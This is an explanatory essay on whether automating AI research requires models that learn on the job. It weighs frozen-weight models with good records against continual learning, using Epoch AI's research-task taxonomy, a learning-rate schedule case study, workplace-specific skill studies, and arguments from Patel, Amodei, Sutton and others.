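# Which parts of AI research depend on skill learned on the job

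## The tasks in machine learning research and the knowledge each uses

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to build and train AI models. They write and debug code, design experiments, interpret the results and choose what to try next. People get better at this work over months in a job. Some of what they learn is useful anywhere, and some applies only to their employer, such as which tests give noisy scores, why an odd-looking line is in the training code, and which idea a colleague tried and dropped. AI models now do much of the same work, but a model's abilities on the hundredth day of a project are the same as on the first, apart from what it gains from any text someone gives it to read.

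AI companies are trying to automate AI research, so it matters whether being unable to learn on the job keeps models from doing it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, expects to have an automated AI researcher by 2028. It also describes a possible feedback loop, in which AI systems find improvements that yield more capable systems, which then find further improvements. If research depends on skill that people can acquire only on the job, a model that cannot learn that way will remain an assistant, but if it depends on facts that a lab could write down, the obstacle is closer to poor record-keeping. A model might also fail because it is worse than a good researcher at telling a sound experiment from a weak one, which has nothing to do with any particular lab.

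### Weights, context and agents

A large language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the model predicts some text or attempts a task, and an algorithm shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. This cycle repeats an enormous number of times. The weights store everything the model has learned, from English grammar to the usual causes of a crashed program. Companies normally stop changing a model's weights when they release it, and the model is then called frozen.

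A frozen model can still take in new information through its context, the text it receives or produces during the current session. The context window limits the length of this text. Models often do better because of what is in their context. For example, after reading three of a lab's configuration files, a model will usually write a fourth in the same format. Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, so its effect ends with the session. In *What's so hard about continuous learning?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke likens the context to short-term working memory and contrasts the model with an employee who gets to know a company's systems and may eventually become an expert on them.

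Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means resuming its training on a smaller set of examples, such as one company's code. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but Goedecke argues that it has mostly disappointed as a way to give a model an employee's familiarity with a codebase. He says a model fine-tuned on a repository (a project's stored code) does not learn how the repository works. He does not know why, but one of his guesses is that a single codebase is too little data to shift a model that has already trained on so much. His evidence is mainly commercial, since he would expect the large coding companies to sell such fine-tuned models as a leading product if they worked reliably. This is a practitioner's inference and is not based on a controlled experiment.

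The wider term is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. People use it both for further changes to the model's weights and for a store of notes that the model writes and later reads back into its context, as in several long-term memory methods. Goedecke counts only changes to the weights as real learning. Either approach, if it worked, would be enough for a lab that wants its work done.

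Most AI research is now done with agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, such as a code editor and a computer cluster. Its scaffold is the software that supplies the tools, instructions and memory. *AIM* (2026), a paper on managing the ideas that such agents pursue, describes the usual cycle, in which the agent proposes an approach, writes the code, runs the experiment, reads the score and uses the accumulated evidence to choose the next attempt. After two days in this loop, an agent may have much information about the project in its context, but its weights have not changed.

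### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

"AI research" is too broad a label for deciding what a model lacks. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho proposed a finer division in *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a June newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. O*NET is a database of about 1,000 US occupations and their tasks. Its entry for computer and information research scientists is too general to divide up AI research; one listed task is to analyze problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software. Denain, Kwon and Ho therefore used published literature and brainstorming to compile over sixty tasks from a frontier AI company's research workflow, which they sorted into six categories. Envisioning's glossary entry on the proposal, *O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), lists these as Decide, Design, Build, Run, Analyze and Communicate.

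The tasks are finely divided. The "Run" category, for example, has separate subcategories for keeping hardware clusters healthy, keeping public services stable, and monitoring runs. Monitoring means watching training and evaluation jobs in progress, catching problems as they emerge, and correcting the run. The researchers split a task whenever they thought AI would automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how far current AI automates each task.

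| Rating | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drives most of the work and reviews all of it |
| 3, collaborates | Completes large pieces under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
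| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a general request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | Completes the task from start to finish | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI's researchers call the ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt, and they ask readers to point out tasks that they missed or described wrongly. A deeper problem, in their view, is that future AI systems might make progress in ways unlike human research, and a list of human tasks would then miss what mattered. Some tasks might also become unnecessary, such as writing memos, which AI systems may not need to send each other. The newsletter gives its writers' opinions, which Epoch AI does not necessarily share. The approach has spread nonetheless, and Anthropic now publishes figures on how much of its own research AI performs, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside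 frontier labs*.

A reader can learn from a rating on this scale who does the work, but not why a person is still needed. A 2 for monitoring runs could mean that models do not know the lab's cluster, or that they cannot tell a harmless fluctuation from the start of a failure. To separate those explanations, we need to look at what each task requires. Five broad tasks are enough for this: writing code, debugging, designing experiments, interpreting results and choosing what to work on. They correspond roughly to Epoch's first five categories, with monitoring runs falling mostly under debugging. Chan and colleagues use an even simpler division into generating ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results.

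### One experiment through the five tasks

A researcher may draw on four kinds of knowledge in these tasks. General skill is what any competent machine learning engineer brings to a new job. Local knowledge is what a person knows about one lab, codebase or project that an equally skilled outsider does not. Some of it is in documents, logs and code comments, and the rest is only in people's heads. Tacit knowledge is what people use but have not written down, or cannot fully write down. Research judgement, often called taste, is the ability to tell good questions, sound designs and sufficient evidence from poor ones. People develop it through the experience of seeing many results, but unlike local knowledge, they can still use it when they change employers.

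Testing a new learning-rate schedule is a small project that uses all four. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high, training becomes unstable; if it is too low, training crawls. Teams therefore vary it over a run according to a schedule. The long-standing choice is cosine decay, which, after a short warm-up, follows the formula

rate(t) = min + ½ (max − min)(1 + cos(πt/T))

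where t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. Because T appears in the formula, the team has to fix the length of the run before it starts. The newer warmup–stable–decay schedule, or WSD, holds the rate at its maximum for most of the run and lowers it sharply over roughly the last 10 to 20 percent. A team using WSD can lengthen the flat stretch if more computing time turns up.

Hugging Face, a company that trains and hosts open AI models, compared the two while preparing SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, and described the test in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). A researcher at another lab might wonder whether to switch.

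**Choosing what to work on.** The first decision is whether the test deserves any computing time. General knowledge of the literature helps, because earlier studies found that WSD matches cosine decay, so switching would probably add flexibility without improving the finished model. Written local knowledge may settle the question. For example, Marin, an open language-model project, published an experiment log called *Deciding the optimal lr schedule (which is cosine)*. It describes training models with half a billion weights on 200 billion tokens (word fragments) under several schedules, and reports that cosine decay beat WSD with a flat middle stretch at a high peak learning rate. A newcomer to Marin who had read only Hugging Face's account would expect a tie, but could skip the experiment after finding this log.

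Other relevant facts may not be in any log, such as a manager's plan to extend the next big run if a new cluster arrives early. That plan would make WSD attractive even if the test showed no difference in quality. Someone also has to judge whether to run this test or one of the dozen others that could use the same machines. The choice matters because tests can take a lot of computing time. Hugging Face ran over 100 trial experiments for SmolLM3, which together with debugging took 161,280 GPU hours (hours of work by one AI chip), compared with 276,480 for the main training run.

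**Designing the experiment.** Much of the design follows rules that any trained researcher knows, such as changing one thing at a time and giving both schedules the same model and data. Hugging Face's standard trial model has 1 billion weights and trains on 45 billion tokens, which takes about a day and a half on one machine with eight chips. Choosing the tests also draws on local knowledge that the team had written down. The team had dropped one common benchmark, SIQA, because its scores were too noisy to separate one setup from another. An outsider who didn't know this might easily have put it back.

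The harder design question is which peak learning rate to use. In the Marin test, runs that peaked at 0.008 did much better than a baseline at 0.0008, and cosine's advantage over a flat WSD appeared among the high-rate runs. Hugging Face's baseline configuration peaks at 0.0005, which may be why the two teams reached different answers, although their models and quantities of data also differed. A careful designer would test more than one peak rate, which requires more runs. Knowing when the extra runs are worthwhile takes judgement, as does knowing how small a trial can be before its result no longer applies to the real model. Hugging Face's rule of thumb is to rule out a change for a large model if it hurts a small one, but to test it for longer before trusting it if it helps.

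**Writing the code.** The schedule is a few lines of arithmetic, which general skill is enough to write. This is also a verifiable task, meaning that an automatic test or metric can score the result, because a test can compare the learning rate at each step with the formula. Finding where those lines belong takes local knowledge. Nanotron, the training software that Hugging Face used, has about 66,000 lines. A search will find the right file in a tidy codebase, but an untidy one may have a second setting elsewhere that silently overrides the first and that only the person who added it remembers.

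**Debugging.** If the loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) jumps a few hours into the WSD run, general skill is enough to list likely causes, such as a learning rate that is too high, a bad batch of data, or a failing machine. Local records can help narrow the list. The AI company Prime Intellect has put an operator's habits into text that a frozen model can read. Its *monitor-run* instructions, written for agents that look after jobs in its training software, tell the agent where to find the logs, which metrics to check, and how to restart a job safely. They also tell it to add a dated entry to a status file at each check-in, by default every hour.

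It is unclear how much of the skill such a file can hold. When researchers trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, they spent large parts of the day watching the curves, according to *Infrastructure and platforms for training*. They paused unstable runs, restarted from saved copies, replaced unhealthy machines, and lowered the learning rate when the loss began to look risky. Describing what a risky loss looks like is much harder than writing down the instruction to lower the rate. Chan and colleagues likewise say that monitoring large runs relies on heuristics and interventions made on the fly, and that there is little data on how well AI does it.

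Models can learn little about debugging from the published record. Hugging Face complains that technical reports present what worked and leave out the debugging and the bugs that spoiled a run without being noticed. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026), which describes a system for training research agents, finds that existing training resources also capture final outcomes but omit failed experiments and debugging cycles. A model that learned research mostly from finished papers has therefore seen far fewer failures than a working engineer has. The model lacks general experience of failure, and one lab's notes would supply only a small part of it.

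**Interpreting the results.** It would be a mistake to stop the WSD run because the cosine run is ahead halfway through the comparison. In Hugging Face's test, cosine led on loss and benchmark scores throughout WSD's flat stretch because cosine had already begun to lower its learning rate and WSD had not. Once WSD's rate began to fall, its results improved almost in a straight line, and the two finished about level. Hugging Face now advises applying a decay to a copy of the WSD model before comparing the two mid-run.

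Before anyone wrote that advice down, a researcher had to understand the theory well or remember having been misled. Now a model can read it in a sentence. As people document what they have learned, written knowledge can replace judgement in more tasks, and a good search may be enough for a task that required long experience a year earlier.

Some of the skill in reading results remains hard to write down. To set the peak learning rate for SmolLM3, the team compared several values on the 3-billion-parameter model. A rate of 0.0003 scored slightly better than 0.0002, so an automatic scorer would have picked it. The team chose 0.0002 because the higher rate carried more risk of instability over the full run of 30 days on 384 chips, a risk that the short trial could not measure.

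### The newcomer comparison

Hugging Face calls training language models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and says that a team which trains a model every quarter will improve much faster than one which trains a model every year. This is credible because Hugging Face has trained models itself, but it doesn't specify what the faster team learns. The team could be learning facts about its own software and machines, or judgement that would be just as useful at a rival lab. The difference matters a great deal for a model whose weights are frozen, because a lab could give the model those facts in a document, but the judgement has to come from its training.

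One way to separate the two is to give the same task to people who differ only in local knowledge. In this example, which uses invented figures, three people can each find and fix the cause of the loss spike from the schedule test.

| Who does the task | Hours (invented) |
|---|---|
| An insider with a year in the lab | 2 |
| An equally skilled newcomer, without records | 20 |
| An equally skilled newcomer, with all the lab's records | 8 |

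The insider and the unaided newcomer have the same general skill and judgement, so the 18-hour difference between them is the time that local knowledge saves on this task. Access to the records saves the newcomer 12 of those hours, or two thirds. The newcomer spends the other 6 reading the records and working out what they don't cover.

If a frozen model with the same records needs 14 hours, it is 12 hours slower than the insider. Only 6 of those hours can be put down to never having worked in the lab, because a skilled newcomer with the same documents and the same gaps is 6 hours slower than the insider. The model's other 6 hours must come from something else, such as weaker judgement, weaker debugging, or trouble finding the relevant page in a long file. More documentation of the lab would not be the natural remedy for any of these.

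The comparison can also favour the model. If the model finished in 3 hours, it would still lack the insider's unwritten knowledge, but that would hardly matter because its speed or breadth would have made up for it.

Such a comparison is hard to run properly. Someone who has already seen a bug can't be tested on it afresh, so the comparison needs several people of matched skill. Matching them is hard when a year in the job has also improved the insider's judgement. Hours are an awkward unit for software that produces text faster than anyone can read it. It would often be fairer to give each participant the same set of problems and count how many they solve within a fixed budget.

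The newcomer also learns how the codebase fits together over the 8 hours, and works better in the last hour than in the first. A model can do this only through its context. Part of its shortfall might therefore reflect slower learning during the task, even though both started with the same information. Giving both a series of similar tasks would help distinguish slower learning from a lack of skill at the start. If the newcomer's time fell from 8 hours to 3 by the fifth bug while the model's stayed at 14, the model would be failing to learn from the work. If both improved at the same pace and the model remained 6 hours behind, it would be more likely that the model lacked general skill or judgement from the start.

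## The case that research needs learning on the job

The best-known advocate of this view is Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers. In 2025 he argued that AI models would not replace most workers until the models could learn from their work as people do. Ilya Sutskever, Andrej Karpathy and Rich Sutton, all prominent AI researchers, have also said that today's models lack an important kind of learning. The four mostly discuss jobs or intelligence in general, so applying their claims to AI research requires a further argument.

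### Patel's essays of 2025

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays for his business. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do.) He rates the models five out of ten at these tasks, which are short and involve only language. A new employee might start no higher but would improve with feedback. Patel thinks people are useful mainly because they build up context, study their own failures and find small improvements as they practise. His video editors became very good this way, without anyone designing a training exercise for each part of their job.

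Patel compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student tries to play, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries a difficult piece. Patel says no student will learn the instrument this way, however good the notes become. *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, August 2026) uses the same example against systems in which a model leaves itself notes between sessions. But playing an instrument is a physical skill, and physical skills are among the hardest to convey in writing. Much of what a researcher learns about a codebase is easier to write down.

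Patel partly allows for this. He found that a model's suggestions improved once he rewrote a few of its paragraphs. A summary could carry some of this in-context learning into the next session, but he expects summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, which he calls very text-based. Even in software, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an optimisation that he and the agent had worked out together, because the summary of their session left out the reason for it. This is the part of the essay closest to AI research, but it supports his view only weakly, because a one-line comment in the code might have prevented the mistake.

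*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) gives a better example of skill specific to one workplace. A biologist told Patel that her work involved deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that this was a textbook image-classification problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel answers that the training would have to fit the way her lab prepares slides, and that the lab would need another training pipeline for each new small task. A person can learn each task from a few corrections.

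In the December essay, Patel also disputed some forecasters' expectation that labs will build an automated researcher with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. These forecasters expect millions of copies of this researcher to then work out how AI can learn from experience. Patel called this "super implausible", because the system would lack a child's learning abilities yet have to solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He added that the labs did not seem to believe it either, since they were paying for training in web browsing and spreadsheets. That training would be unnecessary if an automated researcher were about to produce models that could pick up such skills by themselves.

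Neither point is strong. People often build machines that do things their makers cannot. The best chess engines, for example, beat their own programmers. Labs now sell their models to banks and consultancies, which is enough reason to train them on spreadsheet work, whatever the labs expect in three years.

### Sutskever, Karpathy, Sutton and Javed

Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about continual learning on the Dwarkesh Podcast, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*. In that November 2025 interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he describes superintelligence as a mind that can learn to do any job but need not know how to do every job when it is released. He compares it to a brilliant, eager fifteen-year-old who knows little and goes out to become a programmer or a doctor.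 Deployment would therefore include a period of trial and error.

He is describing the system he would like to build, and his description leaves open whether a frozen model could do AI research. He also sees a broader problem with current models than a lack of experience in one workplace. The Dwarkesh Podcast page for the interview quotes him as saying that they "generalize dramatically worse than people". A model that generalizes that badly would make poor use of a lab's records even if they were complete.

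Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, said on the same podcast in October 2025 that agents had no continual learning, so a user could not tell them something and expect them to remember it. He listed this among several weaknesses, including poor computer use, and thought fixing them all would take about a decade. He suggested that sleep may turn a person's experience of the day into lasting knowledge, and that models have no equivalent.

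He also had an example from AI research. When he wrote nanochat, a small codebase for training a chat model, agents were little help to him because they kept misreading his code. He had written his own routine for synchronizing several chips during training, and the agents kept trying to replace it with the standard component. They were following habits from their training data, even though they could read his routine. A human assistant would probably have needed only one correction, so learning on the job would have helped, but so would being better in general at noticing when code departs from the usual pattern.

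Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed make the most general argument. They founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning. In the Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that all learning is continual and that a special term is needed only because of recent habits in AI. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent can only approximate it and has to keep updating the approximation.

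Continuing to learn can help an agent with limited memory even if its environment never changes. Suppose an agent works in a building with 1,000 rooms but can remember only 10. If training fixes which 10 it remembers, it will only ever know 1 percent of the building. If it can replace old memories, and usually stays in one corridor for weeks, it can know almost every room it enters. Sutton, Anna Koop and David Silver demonstrated this effect in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007), where a program that kept adjusting outperformed any fixed solution on a simple prediction problem whose rules stayed the same. They found a similar advantage in a program that played Go.

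An AI lab is like the building, except that people also keep changing the lab. The weights of a model that finished training in March contain nothing about code written in June. However, the big world argument requires only that some part of the system keeps changing, and a model's context does. An agent that reads the current code before each task replaces old information in its context with relevant information. The argument therefore counts against models with frozen weights only if the context is too small, or too poor a form of memory, for what a researcher needs to learn.

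Patel took up this question in June 2026. In Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he first states the opposing view. People often say that employees need six months or more to become net productive, but a model might one day hold all six months of work in its context. His main objection is the memory this would take. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, has 70 billion weights of 16 bits each and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its weights store

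70 billion × 16 bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.075 bits per token.

Each token in the model's context, by contrast, takes up 320 kilobytes, about 35 million times as much. A million tokens of context would need 320 gigabytes, more than twice the space of the model. Patel thinks the compression in the weights is also part of what makes learning useful, because people get better at a job by remembering a few lessons rather than a transcript of every day.

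He grants that researchers already have several ways to shrink the memory a context needs, and he doesn't think model architecture is the basic obstacle. Putting the lessons into the weights is hard because one workplace supplies too few examples, as Goedecke suspected of a single codebase. The coding company Cursor updates its autocomplete model from use, but that model learns a single skill from over 400 million requests a day. 张 reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that Charlie O'Neill of the model-training company Baseten described another problem on a panel hosted by Patel. Models begin to lose older abilities after several hundred small updates, O'Neill said, and reinforcement learning causes less forgetting but adds little new knowledge.

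### The argument in steps

None of these people sets out a complete argument about AI research. Put together, their claims support one like this:

1. An experienced researcher's advantage in a lab comes largely from what they have learned there.
2. Much of this cannot be passed on in writing, so even a highly skilled newcomer has to acquire it through practice.
3. A frozen model cannot acquire it through practice, because its context cannot hold what months of work would teach.
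4. Speed, wide knowledge and huge numbers of attempts do not make up for the lack.
5. Therefore, a frozen model cannot replace an experienced researcher, however good the lab's records are.

Frozen weights are fixed by definition, but every other claim in the first four steps is empirical, including how much a context can hold. Each of these claims could be true of one research task and false of another. Patel's evidence comes mostly from editing and writing for a podcast, where quality depends on the taste of one host and one audience. His 2025 essays offer little evidence that many attempts cannot make up for a lack of experience. The claim about experienced researchers is easier to check, because economists have studied what happens to skilled people in other professions when they change workplaces.

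### Surgeons and stock analysts

Some surgeons operate at several hospitals in the same months, so differences in a surgeon's results between hospitals must come from something other than the surgeon's general skill. In *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), Robert Huckman and Gary Pisano used this to study 38,577 heart bypass operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals in Pennsylvania in 1994 and 1995, adjusting the death rates for how ill the patients were. About 3 percent of patients died. The more operations a surgeon had recently performed at a hospital, the lower the death rate among that surgeon's patients there, but recent operations at other hospitals made no significant difference.

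So part of what the surgeons gained from practice at one hospital did not carry over to others. Huckman and Pisano suggest that this part came from familiarity with the hospital's own staff and equipment, though they call their evidence for this preliminary. Their study resembles the comparison between an insider and an equally skilled newcomer without records. It did not include the equivalent of a newcomer with all the records, so it cannot show whether a good briefing on each hospital's team would have closed the gap.

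Stock analysts work with documents and numbers, so their work is closer to AI research. Boris Groysberg, Ashish Nanda and Nitin Nohria followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 US investment banks from 1988 to 1996 for *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (2004). Of those who changed banks, 46 percent did poorly in the following year. Performance dropped by about 20 percent on average and had not recovered five years later.

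*Can They Take It With Them?* (2008), a later analysis by Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Nanda, found that the loss depended on the kind of move. Analysts who went to a bank with similar resources did worse for two years. Those who moved to a better-equipped bank, or who brought teammates along, showed no significant decline. Much of what the others lost was therefore the support of their colleagues and bank rather than knowledge in their own heads. However, the analysts' standing came from an annual magazine poll of investors, whose votes may partly reflect a bank's reputation and sales force. Analysts also choose when to leave, and some may have left because their work was already slipping.

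Both studies make it credible that a skilled professional's performance can depend heavily on the workplace. They provide less evidence that nobody could have written the missing knowledge down, which is the claim that matters most for a frozen model.

### How long new researchers take

AI researchers change employers often, and some are productive almost at once. Aidan Gomez was an undergraduate intern at Google when he helped create the transformer, the design behind today's language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the resulting paper, credits him and Łukasz Kaiser with building a new codebase that greatly improved the results and sped up the research. In July 2023, xAI introduced a founding team hired from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other labs, and that November it announced its first large model, Grok-1. In his own December essay, Patel names hiring from rivals as one possible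 reason no lab has been able to keep a lead.

People remember these cases because they went well. They are also weak evidence about learning an existing system, since the intern helped replace the old codebase and the founders of xAI began without one. A researcher who joins a large lab has to work with years of other people's code.

The evidence on software developers is better. In *Developer Fluency* (2010), Minghui Zhou and Audris Mockus studied how developers' output changed with time on a project. The number of tasks a developer finished each month levelled off within a few months in small and medium projects, and within a year in large ones. But when they adjusted for the difficulty of the tasks, productivity was still rising after three years, when their measurements ended. Developers also moved steadily towards work that mattered more to customers and to the rest of the system. Some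 of that shift may reflect managers' growing trust, since teams rarely give their most important components to newcomers.

If AI labs are like ordinary software workplaces, a new researcher can soon complete routine tasks at a normal rate but may need years to match colleagues on the hardest ones. Both sides would then be partly right. This is an inference, because no comparable measurements seem to exist for researchers at AI labs.

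Patel quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled, enterprising immigrants fit into a new economy immediately and says that a human-like AI would do the same. A defender of Patel's view can also reply that newcomers settle in quickly because they learn on the job, since a person who is useful after a month has had a month of practice. The reply is fair, but the argument then depends on how the newcomer learned during that month. A lab could give a model much of the same material if the newcomer mostly read documents and asked colleagues for facts, but it would be harder to supply what the newcomer learned if they improved mainly by making mistakes and being corrected.

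Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted that models were held back by an inability to learn on the job. In a comment beneath Patel's June 2025 essay, he agreed that such learning is very useful and accepted that the lack of it might be the limiting factor for podcast work. But in autonomous software engineering, he wrote, AI could not yet match people who had three hours for a task. Three hours is too short for much learning on the job, so he mainly blamed the models' poor skills as agents and general confusion. Models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they made that progress without learning from each workplace. Greenblatt also predicted that AI would probably automate AI research before it could match the best people at learning from few examples.

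### Patel's change of forecast

Patel has since come to expect much the same order of events. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published in November 2026, he writes that earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is that AI research, like mathematics, produces many results that a computer can check.

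Patel did not withdraw the argument about learning on the job. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he said he had spent a year and a half arguing that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities. He still considers them worse than people at almost everything, and says that GPT-6 can solve famous open problems in mathematics but cannot be his video editor. But he now gives the argument less weight in AI research, where he thinks rapid progress on checkable problems can make up for the missing abilities. This is hard to reconcile with his December 2025 essay, which called it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn could discover how to build one that has it. He now expects automated research to come first and to produce AI with the general abilities of a person.

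## The case that a frozen model with good records is enough

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued since 2025 that AI models can achieve a great deal without learning on the job. On the Big Technology Podcast (2025), the host, Alex Kantrowitz, read him Patel's complaint that users are stuck with the abilities a model comes with. Amodei replied that language models could still transform the economy even if nobody ever solved continual learning. He expected longer contexts to fill many, but not all, of the gaps.

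A frozen model might be enough for AI research because it can get local knowledge from records, or because the research can advance without much of it. Amodei mostly makes the first argument, while Patel's November 2026 essay relies more on the second.

### Reading the codebase

In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei told Patel that new engineers often expect to need six months to understand a codebase, but a model does this in its context. He said unfamiliarity with the codebase is not high among the complaints he sees about Claude Code. Some engineers at Anthropic no longer write any code, and others let Claude write the kernels (low-level programs for AI chips) that they used to write themselves.

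A frozen model with good records is plausibly enough for a small project. All 66,000 lines of Hugging Face's Nanotron would fit in a context window of a million tokens, at roughly ten tokens a line, and Amodei estimates that a million words would take him days or weeks to read. A large lab's codebase is too big to load whole, so an agent has to search for the relevant files and may miss some.

Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase acts as an external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as a concession, since it implies that a model can get what it needs by reading. He is largely right about writing code. But code records what a team decided and usually leaves out the reasons and the failed attempts, which matter more in debugging and in designing experiments. A model may also fail to use the code well even when it is in context, as Karpathy found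 with nanochat.

Amodei's evidence is informal, and his company sells the product. People who are used to explaining their codebase to an agent every morning may no longer think to complain about it. Patel countered with a 2025 study in which experienced developers worked on projects they knew well. By his account, they felt more productive with AI but got about 20 percent less done. The models in the study were much weaker than today's, and the fall in output alone does not show whether the models lacked knowledge of the projects or general skill.

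In reply, Amodei said that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself about productivity. He put the total speed-up from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier. That is small for a company where some engineers had stopped writing code. Amdahl's law, which he mentioned, helps explain it. If coding makes up a share f of the work and becomes s times as fast, then

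overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f/s)

If coding were a sixth of the work, even instant coding would make the whole only 1.2 times as fast. If it were half of the work, an overall speed-up of 1.2 would mean coding had become only 1.5 times as fast. Amodei's estimate is out of date, and Patel cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled within a year. The formula still limits how much a lab can gain from a model that reads code quickly but can't help decide which experiments to run.

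### Notes in place of experience

Programmers record their work by writing code, but much of what researchers learn is lost unless someone deliberately writes it down. An agent could do this after each task by writing a few short notes that every later session will load, such as which benchmark the team has dropped. It could also write a longer account of what it tried and found, which stays on disk until a later session needs it. After tracing a loss spike to a faulty data file, for example, the agent might add a one-line warning to its short notes, with a pointer to the full diagnosis.

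Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this general kind of progress will be enough. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, his August 2025 reply to Patel, he argues that continual learning as Patel describes it does not matter for AI's current path. Transformer quotes his prediction that scaling up existing systems will give "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". Amodei is more cautious, describing in-context learning as similar to a person's learning on the job but a little weaker and shorter-lived.

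Permanent notes take up space in the context window, but not much. Suppose an agent has a window of a million tokens and keeps half of it free for its current task. If it adds 5,000 tokens of permanent notes a day, the notes will take 100 days to fill the other half. They would take much longer if most of them only pointed to files.

Keeping everything in context is far more demanding. Patel doubted that a context could hold six months of work, which he thought might need 10 million or even 100 million tokens. He said context windows had hardly grown since reaching 128,000 tokens in 2023, and models got worse at using very long ones. He understated their size, since several companies already offered windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. Amodei considers longer contexts an engineering problem. He blamed the loss of quality on training models on short contexts and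 then letting customers use long ones.

In 2025 Amodei told the Big Technology Podcast that nothing in principle prevented a context of 100 million words, about as many as a person hears in a lifetime. At the 320 kilobytes per token that Patel gives for Llama 3 70B, storing that context would take over 40 terabytes, roughly 300 times the space of the model itself. Newer designs need less memory, but the memory required is why people who want agents to remember months of work usually turn to notes.

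The agent then has to decide what to write by guessing what information a fresh session will lack. This is difficult when it cannot easily tell what it learned in this session from what it had at the start. Claude Code failed at this when its summary left out the reason for Patel's optimisation. Developers could train models to do better. A model would write notes in one session and use them to attempt related tasks in another, and its score on those tasks would determine the reward for the notes. AI companies have a commercial reason to do something like this, because agents already summarize their own work when the context fills up.

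Such training depends on getting scores soon. A developer can tell within hours whether a note about a data loader helped an agent fix the next bug. It may take a year to learn whether a note about a promising research direction was good, and by then much else will have changed. Notes are therefore most likely to replace experience in debugging and routine experiments, and least likely to replace it in choosing what to work on.

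Records can also capture some knowledge that nobody has written down, because an agent can ask people questions. When Patel asked how a model could match an editor who had worked for him for six months, Amodei said it would study earlier interviews and the history of edits, then talk to Patel and his staff. A researcher can answer a question about next year's computing budget, but people cannot always explain how they recognize something, as with the biologist who had to tell macrophages from lookalikes. Labelled examples might then teach a model more than an explanation would. Amodei says that models learn from examples in their context, but some skills may need more examples than a lab has.

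### A new model every few months

A model's notes need to last only until the next model replaces it. On the Big Technology Podcast, Amodei described an industry that produces a better model every few months. A lab could add its recent code, experiment logs and internal documents to the training data for each new model. The weights would then hold the lab's older knowledge, and the context would need to hold only what had happened since.

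Training on records might even pass on knowledge that nobody wrote down. A lab that has kept the settings and results of 5,000 experiments could hide the results, ask a model to predict them, and reward accurate predictions. The model might learn which kinds of change tend to stop helping at larger scales, although no researcher had described the pattern. Amodei outlined a related idea in 2025, in which an inner loop of learning runs within one episode of work and an outer loop improves the agent over many episodes. He thought this might be a way to achieve continual learning.

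One lab produces little text compared with a model's training data. If 1,000 researchers each wrote 5,000 tokens on 250 days of the year, they would produce 1.25 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of 1 percent of the 15 trillion that Llama 3 70B trained on. A lab could repeat or emphasize its own records in training, and logs from its agents would add much more text. Still, a model may pick up the style of such a small collection without learning how the lab's systems work, as Goedecke suspects happens with fine-tuning on a codebase.

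Cost is less of a problem than it may seem. In practice, developers can continue training from a model's existing weights, mixing in older data to limit forgetting, although Transformer says they have to retrain the model on everything it already knew plus the new material. Confidentiality may be a greater worry. A lab is unlikely to want its unpublished methods in the weights of a model it sells to the public, so it would probably need a separate version for its own staff.

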